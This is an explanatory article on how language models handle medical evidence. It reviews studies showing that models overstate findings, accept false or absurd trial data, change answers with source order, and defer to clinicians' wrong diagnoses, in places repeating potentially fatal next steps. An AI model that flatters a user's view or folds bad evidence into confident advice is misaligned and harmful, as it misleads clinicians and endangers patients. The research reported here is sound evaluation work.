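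In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models made broader claims than the texts did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The models' summaries were also more likely than human-written ones to contain broad generalisations (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

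An odds ratio of 4.85 compares odds, so it does not mean that broad claims were almost five times as common. If 20% of the human summaries contained one, the odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.85 gives a share of about 55% for the models, which is 2.7 times the human share.

A broad claim can still be right. If five large trials had already found the same thing, "reduces" would be a fair summary of the sixth. The test counts departures from the text, whether or not they are false. But newer models tended to do worse than older ones on this measure, so there is no reason to assume that general progress in AI will stop models from overgeneralising.

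### When two trials point in opposite directions

A model that combines several studies can lose doubt in another way, by averaging them. Suppose two trials test a drug to prevent strokes. Each reports a risk ratio, which is the risk of a stroke on the drug divided by the risk without it, so a figure below 1 favours the drug. One trial finds 0.70 and the other 1.20. Reviewers who give them equal weight average the logarithms of the ratios, so that a halving and a doubling cancel out:

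$$\exp\left(\frac{\ln 0.70+\ln 1.20}{2}\right)=\sqrt{0.70\times 1.20}\approx 0.92$$

A model might report 0.92 as "no difference". A reviewer would look at several other things before writing that.

The pooled confidence interval depends on how the reviewer treats disagreement between trials. Suppose two large trials have intervals of 0.60 to 0.82 and 1.03 to 1.40. A common-effect model assumes that both trials estimate the same true effect and attributes their disagreement to chance. It gives a pooled interval of 0.82 to 1.02, which looks like fairly precise evidence that the drug does little, even though one trial found a clear benefit and the other a clear harm.

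A random-effects model allows the true effect to differ from trial to trial. When two equally weighted trials differ by more than chance would be expected to produce, the usual version sets the standard error at half the distance between their logarithms, here 0.2695. The interval becomes

$$\exp(-0.087 \pm 1.96\times 0.2695)\approx 0.54 \text{ to } 1.55$$

With only two trials, even this interval is probably too narrow, because two results are a poor guide to how much results vary.

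The reviewer then asks how common strokes are in these patients. Suppose the smallest difference that matters is 10 strokes per 1,000. If 4 in 1,000 untreated patients have a stroke, the interval runs from about 2 fewer strokes per 1,000 to 2 more, and the reviewer can fairly write that the drug makes no important difference. If 200 in 1,000 have a stroke, the interval runs from about 90 fewer to 110 more, so the right summary is "we do not know".

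The reviewer also looks for why the trials disagree. If the second trial used a much higher dose, as NOR-TEST 2 did with tenecteplase, the average result applies to neither dose, and the reviewer would report the two doses separately. If the first trial was badly run and lost many patients before the end, the reviewer would trust it less, and the remaining evidence would point towards harm. A summary that pools results without regard to quality gives the badly run trial as much weight as the other.

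A Cochrane review of the cholera vaccine Shanchol, which Polzak and colleagues reproduce in part, includes two trials with almost equal weight. After two years, their risk ratios were 0.24 and 0.55. The pooled risk ratio was 0.36, with an interval of 0.16 to 0.81, wider than that of either trial. The reviewers estimated that 95% of the variation between the results was not due to chance. But vaccinated people had far fewer cases of cholera in both trials, so the results differed only in how well the vaccine worked. The reviewers concluded that the vaccine reduces cases and rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate.

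### Matching the conclusions of Cochrane reviews

Polzak and colleagues built a benchmark called MedEvidence to test whether models reach the same conclusions as Cochrane reviewers when given the same studies. They selected Cochrane reviews published between January 2014 and April 2024 that had no more than 12 references, all with at least an abstract in PubMed. Three annotators turned conclusions from 100 of these reviews into 284 questions, such as whether a device implanted through a catheter prevents more strokes than drugs do.

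For each question, the model received the studies behind the reviewers' conclusion and chose one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. "Insufficient data" meant no study had enough data for the reviewers to analyse. "Uncertain effect" meant the reviewers had analysed the data but could not draw a definite conclusion.

The team tested 24 models with between 7 billion and 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) did best, with 62.4% of answers correct (95% confidence interval 56.4% to 68.5%), and GPT-4.1 (April 2025) scored 60.4%. Random guessing would score 20%. On 53 of the questions, every model was wrong.

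Some of the weaker models lost marks for format. Eight of them gave a valid answer to fewer than 60% of the questions, and anything else counted as an error. Format does not explain the whole shortfall, though, because on average only 58.1% of the valid answers were correct.

Recall is the share of questions with a given correct answer that a model gets right. It varied in the same way across the models:

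| Correct answer | Recall, averaged over the models |
|---|---|
| Higher, lower | Best |
| No difference, insufficient data | Slightly lower |
| Uncertain effect | Lowest, and poor in every model |

Even the models that scored above 40% overall seldom chose "uncertain effect", and they often confused it with "no difference".

One of the 53 questions that no model answered correctly asked whether schools that test pupils' contacts daily for COVID-19 have more infections than schools that send them home for ten days. The one relevant trial had no test results for staff in many schools, and its confidence interval ran from fewer infections to more, so the reviewers called the effect uncertain. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", relying on a rate ratio of 0.96 with an interval of 0.75 to 1.22, which is compatible with anything from a quarter fewer infections to a fifth more. The ratio also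 covered only infections with symptoms, while the question asked about all infections. The full article was openly available, so the models could have had the details needed to answer correctly.

Another of the 53 is less clearly the models' mistake. The question was whether draining the area after surgery affects how often lymphocysts (pockets of lymph fluid) form in the short term. In one study, drained patients had more complications but less free fluid in the abdomen. In the other, the difference was not significant. DeepSeek V3 described the conflict and answered "uncertain effect". The reviewers had pooled the results and found no significant difference, so the benchmark's correct answer was "no difference".

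The annotators used that label whether reviewers wrote "no difference" or "no significant difference", although Cochrane warns its reviewers against confusing the two. Some answers counted as errors may therefore be more careful than the answer key, though it is unclear how many.

The scoring is also generous because the annotators gave "X reduces Y" and "X may reduce Y" the same label, so a model is not penalised for dropping the "may". They discarded conclusions in which the reviewers reported a difference but were very uncertain about it, so MedEvidence cannot show how models word such findings, which are among the easiest to overstate.

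### Do models distrust weak studies?

Polzak and colleagues conclude that models, unlike human experts, are not sceptical of poor evidence. Their main reasons are that accuracy rose with each step up in the certainty of the evidence and with the share of studies that agreed with the review's conclusion. DeepSeek V3 was right 92.45% of the time when all the studies agreed with the review and 41.21% when none did.

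The link with certainty is hard to interpret because, as the team acknowledges, questions whose correct answer is "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data" cluster at the low end of the certainty scale. Models do badly on "uncertain effect" questions anyway, so the two trends may partly be the same one.

The figures for agreement are also partly circular. To decide whether a study agreed with the review, the team had DeepSeek V3 answer the question from that study alone and checked whether the answer matched. If DeepSeek V3 reaches the reviewers' answer from each study separately, it will tend to reach it from all of them together. When a question has only one study, the two tests are almost identical. The 41.21% is more informative because it shows that the model often found the reviewers' answer when no single study had given it that answer, so it can combine evidence across studies to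 some extent.

The team also explicitly asked the models to appraise the evidence. Acting as a Cochrane review author, each model had to summarise each article, describe the study's design and patients, and grade the evidence using a table of study types. It then answered from its own summaries. The five weakest models improved, but DeepSeek V3's performance fell by nearly 20%, and accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence.

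This doesn't prove that appraisal is useless, because the prompt also made the models answer from summaries instead of the articles, and a summary can drop figures that the answer depends on. And the table of study types would help little when the evidence consists of several randomised trials, some well run and some not.

Training on medical text didn't help either. The medical models did no better than the general-purpose models they were built from, and most did worse. Models that reason at length before answering had no consistent advantage.

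### Results with newer models

The models in MedEvidence are at least a year and a half old and far weaker than the leading models of October 2026. There appear to be no published results for models released in 2026 on either this benchmark or Peters and Chin-Yee's test, so the existing scores don't measure the current error rate. Two newer studies cover related questions.

Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, asked models to write the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses. A model scored the conclusions, and its scores correlated well with those of medical experts (0.81, where 1 is perfect). Models that received the studies did much better than models that answered from memory. But when the researchers supplied factually incorrect evidence, every model they tested worked it into a coherent false conclusion. This failure is partly a side effect of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG),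 in which developers want the model to follow the retrieved papers over its own memory. A model that does so will also tend to follow a bad paper.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) scored ten models on 1,536 Chinese-language items written by physicians. The models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 out of 1 on knowledge of guidelines, but between 0.182 and 0.447 on real-world laboratory scenarios. In those scenarios, they were good at picking out the relevant clinical information (0.770 on average) but poor at matching it to evidence (0.165) or forming a recommendation (0.160). The benchmark tests whether a model applies the right evidence to a patient, not whether it identifies weak evidence. Its automated grader also agreed less with physicians when scoring how models applied evidence, so the lowest scores are among the less certain ones.

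### Why models overstate

One common explanation is training on human preferences. Developers show people pairs of answers and train the model towards the ones they prefer. If people prefer definite answers, the model learns to give them. Polzak and colleagues cite earlier work in which this training made models more overconfident in what they wrote, but they did not test the explanation on MedEvidence. A proper test would give the same studies to two copies of one model, one with preference training and one without, and compare how often each answered "uncertain effect".

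Exam-style scoring may also contribute, because a model does best by guessing when correct answers earn marks and wrong ones lose none. It can't fully explain the MedEvidence results, because that test offered "uncertain effect" as an answer worth the same as the others. If exam-style scoring did contribute to those results, it must have done so earlier, while developers were training and selecting the models.

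Exams make the problem easy to miss. In *Battle of the Bots*, Borgonovo, Matsuo and colleagues (2025) tested 15 systems in April 2025 on 126 multiple-choice questions about bone and joint infections. OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot scored highest, at 94.4%, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each got two fewer questions right. The team deliberately based the questions on only the strongest recommendations in each guideline, so the scores show little about how the systems handle weaker evidence.

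Several of the questions that most systems missed rested on limited evidence. One asked about risk factors for infection after a fracture. The guideline's experts unanimously agreed that smoking was a risk factor, based on low-level evidence, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it. The others mostly picked better-known risks such as diabetes. A multiple-choice exam tests whether a system knows the guideline's conclusion, but not whether it would mention that the evidence is weak.

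Input length is an easier explanation to test, and it matters mainly for smaller models. In MedEvidence, accuracy fell on the longest inputs except among models with more than 100 billion parameters. Part of the decline in the 70-billion-parameter class came from medical models that could take in only 8,000 to 16,000 tokens (pieces of words) at once and had to read longer material in parts. The number of studies made no clear difference. No model reached 60% accuracy even on questions with a single study, where there was nothing to reconcile, so neither length nor disagreement between studies can account for all the errors.

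The remaining explanation is that models often see only abstracts. MedEvidence had the full text of only 114 of its 329 studies because of publishers' licences. The annotators checked that the available text gave numerical results but did not require it to describe how researchers assigned patients to treatments or how many dropped out. A reviewer with the full report might distrust a trial for reasons that its abstract omits. In such cases, a model given only the abstract could not have reached "uncertain effect" by appraising the trial, so comparing it with human experts is unfair.

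To measure how much full text helps, the team reran the test with abstracts only. Most of the strongest models did a little worse. DeepSeek R1, for instance, was 4.8% more accurate with full articles. Many of the weakest models did better on abstracts, by as much as 24.8% for one medical model, probably because the inputs were shorter. Full text therefore seems worth giving to a leading model, but it would not close most of the gap. Every model got the question about the school testing trial wrong, even though that trial was available in full.

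### Errors in OpenEvidence's answers

OpenEvidence acknowledges that AI systems gloss over differences in quality when they summarise several sources, according to Fierce Healthcare. The company said this while launching its letter grades for evidence, so it had a product to promote, but its view fits the results above.

Most published evaluations of OpenEvidence do not test how it summarises weak or mixed studies. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 references that it returned for 150 prompts. They confirmed no invented references, but did not check whether the references supported the answers. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of eleven early evaluations, found that the product did best on structured questions based on guidelines and that its accuracy varied in complex cases.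 Borgonovo and colleagues found a similar pattern across 15 systems, which scored highest where guidelines were clearest.

Jessica Bergsbaken, who teaches at the University of Wisconsin–Madison School of Pharmacy, and four colleagues there looked more closely at how OpenEvidence uses its sources. They published their paper in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy*. According to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a June note on a librarians' blog, the team reviewed the existing literature on OpenEvidence, asked it specific questions about drug treatment, and examined the answers and how they summarised their sources.

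The announcement *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW School of Pharmacy, 8 September 2026) describes two errors by OpenEvidence. The tool gave wrong dosing advice for a heart drug, including a dangerously high dose. When asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarised research that did not apply to the question. Individual questions like these can show that a tool makes errors, but not how often.

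A drug's dose is usually settled, so the first error is a factual mistake and involves no conflict in the evidence. The miscarriage answer is closer to the heart failure example because it applied findings to a question the research had not addressed, which GRADE calls indirectness. A pharmacist who knows the heart drug may spot the wrong dose at once. The misapplied research is harder to catch because the reader has to open the paper to see which patients it studied.

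## How source order, wording and repetition change the answer

A tool's advice should change only when the evidence or the patient changes. When the evidence is split, the advice can also change because the software reordered the same sources, the clinician mentioned a provisional view, or someone repeated the question.

### The same two documents in a different order

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) tests how models handle conflicting sources. Each of its 920 items pairs a yes/no health question with one web page that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. For example, one item asks whether coffee can help people lose weight. One page calls green coffee useful for weight loss, and the other ridicules the idea. The labelled answer is yes, based on a meta-analysis. The pages come from TREC's collections on health misinformation, where human assessors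 had already labelled which side each page took.

*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested six open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on these items in May 2026. Each model's answer was whichever of "YES" and "NO" it gave the higher probability as its next word, so it could not explain itself or reply that the sources disagreed. The table gives averages over the six models; the last column is explained below.

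| Documents supplied | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.824 | 0.151 |
| Correct page only | 0.916 | 0.057 |
| Incorrect page only | 0.425 | 0.456 |
| Both, correct page first | 0.825 | 0.084 |
| Both, incorrect page first | 0.714 | 0.168 |

The models did about as well with the correct page first as they did with no documents, and 11 points worse with the incorrect page first. The correct answer is "no" for 73.5% of the items, so a program that always answered "no" would have beaten the average model when the incorrect page came first.

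All six models were more accurate when the correct page came first, but by very different margins:

| Model (year) | Accuracy, correct page first | Accuracy, incorrect page first | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 0.705 | 0.615 | 25.1% |
| Phi-4 (2024) | 0.847 | 0.653 | 25.2% |
| Meditron3-8B (2025) | 0.785 | 0.713 | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 0.866 | 0.729 | 16.7% |
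| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 0.911 | 0.759 | 16.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 0.836 | 0.815 | 11.4% |

When page order changes the answer to a yes/no question, the answer is right in one order and wrong in the other. The average change of 18.6% and the average accuracy gap of 11.1 points imply that about 15% of answers followed whichever page came first and about 4% followed whichever came last. Qwen3.5-9B had no clear preference for either position, and its gap of 2.1 points could be due to chance. But one in nine of its answers still depended on the order. Its accuracy alone would not reveal this, because the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

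One question was whether exercise can lower cholesterol. Qwen3-8B answered yes when the supporting page came first and no when the opposing page came first, each time with a probability of almost 1. The two pages hardly contradict each other. According to the supporting page, exercise raises HDL, the protective kind of cholesterol, and lowers triglycerides, a different fat. According to the opposing page, exercise strengthens the heart but doesn't directly lower cholesterol. A doctor who read both might ask which kind of cholesterol was meant.

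Source order affects larger models too. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o (2024) got 94.5% of the items right with the correct page first and 81.1% with it second. Some small models did better with the correct page last. BioMed-Llama-3.2-1B, for example, scored 51.4% with it first and 57.3% with it last. Developers therefore can't fix the problem with a general rule about where to put the best source.

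The order effect can also vary between two tests of the same model. Zhang and colleagues found that Meditron3-8B scored 79.6% in one order and 79.8% in the other, while Han and colleagues measured a gap of 7 points. Invisible prompt formatting may explain the difference, since Han and colleagues wrapped each prompt as a chat message, a step that Zhang and colleagues do not describe.

Clinical AI tools usually order passages by their similarity to the clinician's question, so a model that favours the first passage would favour the study whose wording is closest to that question.

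### Confidence when the sources are wrong

A clinician could cope with unstable answers more easily if the model's confidence fell whenever it was likely to be wrong. Researchers measure how well confidence matches accuracy with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.9 to 1.0, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that were right:

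$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf are that bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model's 100 answers fall into two bins. The first has 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.95, and 54 (0.90) are right. The second has 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.75, and 20 (0.50) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.13, compared with 0 for a perfectly calibrated model.

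In Han and colleagues' experiment, the average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.057 with only the correct page to 0.456 with only the incorrect one. Their results imply that the models' average confidence fell by only about 5 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 49. With only the incorrect page, confidence also did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.477, slightly worse than chance.

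Adding a contradicting page did not reliably make the models less sure either. When the researchers started with the incorrect page and placed the correct one in front of it, four of the six models became more certain. The models answered 82% of the items correctly with no documents, so the added page often agreed with what they had learned in training, which may explain the increase. High confidence therefore doesn't show that the sources agree. When the researchers instead added the incorrect page to the correct one, average confidence fell by 5 to 6 points. Han and colleagues also built a score that takes conflict into account when deciding whether a model should decline to answer.

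### When neither source is wrong

The main limitation of these experiments is that one of the two pages in every HealthContradict item is wrong. Both are ordinary web pages, and some of the wrong ones contain errors a clinician would quickly recognize, such as the claim that vaping is completely harmless. In a scientific dispute, both sides may have done sound work. For example, the trials of tenecteplase for stroke used different doses, so the best answer to "is it as safe as alteplase?" includes the dose, which a yes/no test could not give credit for.

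The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how models handle real disputes. The share of answers that changed is more relevant because measuring it requires no answer key. A model's advice should not change just because the order of two papers is swapped, whether or not either paper is wrong. The share could be higher for contested evidence, where a model's training offers no settled answer, or lower for carefully worded abstracts. Testing this would require pairs of sound but conflicting studies.

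The 920 items cover only 81 different questions, or about 11 pairs of pages per question. The significance tests treat the pairs as independent, so the results look somewhat more certain than they are. Han and colleagues also switched off the reasoning modes of two Qwen models. A model that worked through both pages before answering might be less sensitive to their order.

### Following the documents or prior knowledge

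When the retrieved documents conflict with what a model learned in training, it may follow either.

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (January 2026), Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues tested how far models would follow the documents. They took 203 questions from MedEvidence, the benchmark based on Cochrane reviews, along with the trials that answer them. They then replaced the treatment throughout the question and the trials with an invented word such as "blirbex", an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison or illegal drug. They left everything else in the trials unchanged.

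Without the trials, the nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, often answered that the effect of these treatments was uncertain, but when given the trials they mostly gave the answer that had been correct for the original treatment. Instructions to be sceptical helped only a little, raising the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average in every model, compared with the unaltered questions.

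Some of the models' written reasoning showed how they accommodated the nonsense. One response suggested that a "SIM card" in a trial might be a flat, possibly absorbable material. Another calculated the results for the "ladder" group without comment. When the treatment was a poison or illegal drug, up to 80% of responses did not indicate that anything was wrong.

A model may not need to refuse in all of these cases, because the questions ask what the supplied studies show, and the altered studies do show a result. Accepting an unfamiliar drug name is often right, since a drug approved after the model's training would look just like "blirbex". Mo and colleagues make no claim about how models should respond to every altered trial. Answers that accept trials of bowling balls or poisons are better evidence of a problem, because any clinician would suspect an error in such a trial. The test also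 excluded questions on which the original reviewers had found the evidence uncertain, so it measures whether models notice absurd evidence, not weak evidence.

Models can also make the opposite error, repeating a wrong answer after receiving a document that corrects it. Zhang and colleagues gave models the correct page for questions the models had answered wrongly without documents. Llama 3.1 8B was still wrong in 66.5% of cases, and Meditron3-8B, a version of the same model with extra medical training, was still wrong in 38.3%. The incorrect page changed a right answer into a wrong one in 58.7% of cases for Llama and 31.9% for Meditron3.

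In absolute numbers, being misled was a more common failure than clinging to prior knowledge. Both models started out right on about four items in five, so many more items gave them a chance to be misled. The paper's conclusion that models fail more often by clinging to prior knowledge is true only of the two rates, which apply to different numbers of items.

A model can harm patients by relying too heavily on either its training or the documents it retrieves. If it relies on its training, it may keep recommending a practice after a new trial has overturned it, because most of the papers it was trained on are older than the trial. If it always follows the documents, it will repeat the findings of a retracted paper when the search returns one. Mo and colleagues tried two remedies on two small models. The first used another model to flag implausible evidence in advance. The second had the model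 answer from its training, then gave it that answer alongside the trials. Both remedies made the models slightly more cautious, but the models still tended to accept the trials.

### How the clinician's own view steers the model

Clinicians rarely word their questions neutrally. They may include a likely diagnosis or the plan they have in mind, and the model treats this as further evidence.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how a clinician's reasoning changed models' answers on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested 21 configurations of eight models, running each case 20 times. The models listed possible diagnoses and next steps, first from the case alone and then with the clinician's reasoning added. The researchers instructed the models to analyse the case independently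 and not to mimic the clinician.

When the clinician's list of diagnoses included the correct one, the models listed it 20.4 percentage points more often on average. When the researchers removed the correct diagnosis from the clinician's list and added poor next steps, the models listed it 5.4 points less often. Much of the gain may come from copying the clinician's list. The loss is easier to interpret, because the models had the same case notes and had often found the diagnosis without help. The loss ranged from 29.8 points for GPT-4o (2024) to none for Gemini 3 Pro (2025) with high reasoning.

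The models also repeated some of the clinician's suggested next steps that physicians had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these in at least one of its runs, and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 11.1%. A clinician may not notice the repetition because it appears in what looks like an independent analysis.

In another part of the study, the researchers argued for the correct diagnosis when a model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when it had chosen the correct one. GPT-4o switched to the researchers' diagnosis 100% of the time when they were right and 97% of the time when they were wrong, so its agreement was almost no evidence that they were right. GPT-5 (2025) in its reasoning modes switched about 27% of the time when they were right and 6% to 7% of the time when they were wrong. Its agreement was better evidence because it was about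 four times as likely to switch when the researchers were right, but it also rejected most of the valid corrections.

Giving reasons for a claim did not always make it more persuasive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) abandoned a correct diagnosis 42.9% of the time when the researchers gave reasons for the wrong one, and 73.9% of the time when they merely asserted it. Lopez and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that the model may examine stated reasons but treat a bare assertion as expert judgment.

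The study used cases with known diagnoses, so it does not show how models respond to a clinician's view when the evidence is contested. If anything, the effect could be larger then. For example, a model asked about low-dose steroids in vasculitis could find real data to support whichever dose the clinician already preferred.

Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians using easily influenced models ask for the model's answer before giving their own. When the clinician's flawed reasoning began with a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning", GPT-5 without reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the accuracy they had lost, and they still benefited from good reasoning by the clinician.

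### Asking the same question again

A language model writes by drawing each word at random, with some words more probable than others. If "transfuse" and "wait" are almost equally probable, asking the same question twice can produce different advice. If the tool searches for papers before answering, the papers it retrieves may change too.

In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (2025), Landon, Savage and colleagues wrote four short hospital cases in which doctors could reasonably disagree. Each case required a choice between two options, such as whether or not to give a blood transfusion to a patient with borderline haemoglobin. In five separate sessions, the team put every case to six systems: GPT-4o, GPT-o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenEvidence.

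Landon's team found that some models changed their recommendation in two of the five runs, which they report as a consistency of 0.60. That is the lowest possible score with five runs and two options, because the more common answer must appear at least three times. OpenEvidence was the most consistent, while every other model varied on at least one case. In a post for Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, the researchers write that they expected the models to disagree with each other, as six doctors might, but were more surprised that models changed their advice when given the same prompt.

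Four cases are too few to rank the products, and newer models have since replaced all the models tested. *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* found less variation in GPT-4 and PaLM 2, both from 2023, which gave the same treatment recommendation for the same patient in ten repeated runs. Smaller models such as BioGPT tended to give contradictory answers. The two studies' results may differ because Landon's team deliberately chose decisions that could reasonably go either way.

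### Professional disagreement or noise

Varied answers could be a good sign when a clinical decision is close. If half of specialists would transfuse and half would wait, a model that recommends each option about half the time might be reflecting their disagreement. Researchers need to know how specialists divide to check this.

*Large Language Models' Clinical Decision-Making on When to Perform a Kidney Biopsy* (Toal, Hill and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models' answers with those of kidney specialists. A kidney biopsy can identify the disease but carries a small risk of serious bleeding. The researchers put 11 questions about when to do one to 1,181 specialists in 83 countries, and then to eight models between March and June 2024. The specialists were divided, with the most common answer chosen by 31.6% to 66.5% of them, depending on the question. The models matched that answer on 0 to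 6 questions, depending on the model.

GPT-4 and ChatGPT-3.5 each matched the specialists' most common answer on six of 11 questions. The average specialist would match on about as many, because the shares of specialists who chose the most common answers add up to 5.6. GPT-4's score is slightly inflated because it gave two answers on two of those six questions, and the researchers counted a match if either was the most common one.

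The researchers also scored each respondent's overall willingness to do a biopsy from 0 to 44. The most common human answers gave a total of 23. MedLM, Google's medical model, scored 11, as cautious as the lowest 1% of specialists, and Claude 3 scored 34, higher than 99% of them. If these scores are stable, the gap reflects a difference in the models' tolerance of risk, rather than chance or the range of professional opinion. A clinician who used only Claude 3 would have received advice that consistently leaned toward biopsy, with no reason to suspect that most specialists were more cautious.

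Toal and colleagues asked all the questions in a single session, so they can't tell how much each model's answers would vary between sessions. Landon's team repeated their questions but had no survey of doctors to compare with the answers. A study that repeated its questions and surveyed specialists could check whether a model's answers split in the same proportions as the specialists'.

A clinician with one patient can't run such a study, but can ask the tool again in a new session. Suppose it favours one option 70% of the time. Two attempts will give the same answer 58% of the time, so a single repeat will often miss the instability. Five attempts will all agree only 17% of the time, though few clinicians have time for five.

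Consistent answers are also weak evidence that the advice is right. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, repeatedly put 200 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models and scored stability on a scale where 100 means the model always chose the same option. When the models had no documents to consult, stability averaged 94.9 for correct answers and 87.8 for wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient. Comparing several models is not a complete safeguard either, because when the researchers combined models in threes, all three chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions.

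Repeating a question won't reveal an order effect if the software supplies the passages in the same order each time. Qwen3-8B gave both its answers about exercise and cholesterol with near certainty, so a user who asked ten times with the passages in the same order would probably have received ten identical answers. The developer can swap the passages and compare the results, but the clinician usually cannot.

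Comparing the reasons and references behind the answers is more useful to the clinician than counting the answers. A real professional disagreement usually has a source outside the model, such as two guidelines with different thresholds or trials that used different doses. The clinician can check whether the studies behind each answer apply to the patient. If the tool reverses its advice while citing the same studies and giving no new reason, the reversal is probably noise.

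## Detecting contradictions between sources and showing them

Clinicians can weigh a disagreement between two sources only if they know about it. Software can look for disagreements in four steps. It extracts the claims from each passage, matches claims about the same question, classifies each pair as agreeing, contradicting or unrelated, and then checks whether a contradiction is real or comes from a difference in patients, doses, dates or countries.

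*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a tool for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The tool's source documents contain real conflicts. It runs offline on an Android device, retrieves three passages from 87 guideline documents, and uses a small model, Gemma 4 E4B, to write an answer with citations. MAM-AI is a research prototype, and Ren has no data on its use with patients.

### Extracting and matching claims

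One of Ren's questions is what to do when a woman vomits after taking emergency contraceptive pills. The collection contains a midwives' manual from Hesperian, which publishes field guides for places with few resources, and guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO). Extraction should produce three claims:

| Source | Type of pill | Repeat the dose if she vomits within |
|---|---|---|
| Hesperian | High-dose pills containing ethinyl estradiol, an oestrogen | 3 hours |
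| WHO | Combined pills (an oestrogen and a progestin) or progestin-only pills | 2 hours |
| WHO | Ulipristal acetate | 3 hours |

The first two rows conflict, but if the software doesn't extract the type of pill, it may match Hesperian's three hours with WHO's three hours for ulipristal and report that the sources agree.

Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, measured how well a model extracts such details. They used GPT-4o (2024) to extract 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines, and clinicians and medical students checked 1,160 of them. Recommendation strength was fully correct in 94.5% of cases. Fields such as the clinical context and the recommended action were at least partly correct in about 96% to 97%. A partly correct field may still be useless for comparing claims. For example, "emergency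 contraceptive pills" is a partly correct description of the pill in all three rows.

GPT-4o also sometimes misclassified statements. In guidance on nerve-transfer surgery from NICE, Britain's guideline body, it extracted a committee's comment about rehabilitation as a recommendation. A tool that made the same mistake could report a conflict between one country's formal recommendation and another country's comment.

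Matching claims by population, intervention, comparison and outcome would keep the three contraception claims separate. Javadi and colleagues paired sentences by cosine similarity alone, with a cut-off of 0.75, an approach that could easily match a sentence about children with one about adults. They write that scores below 0.70 tended to produce false positives and cut-offs above 0.80 missed subtle contradictions, but they give no error rates.

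The wording of a question can also hide a conflict between sources. If a search returns only one side, no later step can detect the conflict. Ren asked MAM-AI about the same pregnant patient twice, once describing "severe nausea" and once using the medical term, hyperemesis gravidarum. The searches returned different passages. The first answer named several drugs, while the second recommended "an antiemetic" without naming one.

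### Classifying each pair

Developers commonly use natural language inference (NLI) to classify pairs of statements. An NLI classifier estimates the probability that the first statement supports the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral).

The contraception passages show how this can go wrong. Hesperian's advice to repeat the dose after vomiting within three hours also covers vomiting within two hours, when WHO advises repeating it too. A classifier that labels this pair of sentences as entailment is therefore right. The contradiction is in a later sentence, where WHO advises that a woman who vomits more than two hours after taking combined pills needs no extra dose. Software that compares only the two most similar sentences could miss it. Javadi and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which also compares sentences, may miss contradictions between whole documents.

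Comparing many sentences has the opposite drawback of producing false alarms. In Javadi and colleagues' method, one misjudged pair of sentences can make two abstracts look opposed. Suppose a classifier wrongly finds a contradiction in 2% of sentence pairs, and 20 pairs from two abstracts pass the similarity cut-off. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.98^{20}\approx 33\%$$

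Fourteen abstracts, about the average for a question in their study, form 91 pairs. About 30 of those pairs would falsely appear to conflict.

False alarms may help explain why 29% of the abstracts had an average contradiction score of 0.8 or more out of 1. High scores also became more common from the early 2000s, which Javadi and colleagues attribute to the growth of research and the overturning of earlier consensus. But if newer abstracts are longer, the classifier also has more chances to make a mistake.

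Ren measured false alarms in a related task, checking whether source passages support the claims in an AI's answer. The first detector, Lynx-70B (2024), also flagged answers that only left something out or declined to respond. Only 36% to 57% of its flags were genuine failures, depending on the model and prompt, so Ren had GPT-5 (2025) reread every flagged answer and sort the flags by cause. If a tool passed such flags straight to clinicians, about half would be false alarms.

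### The conflicts in MAM-AI's guidelines

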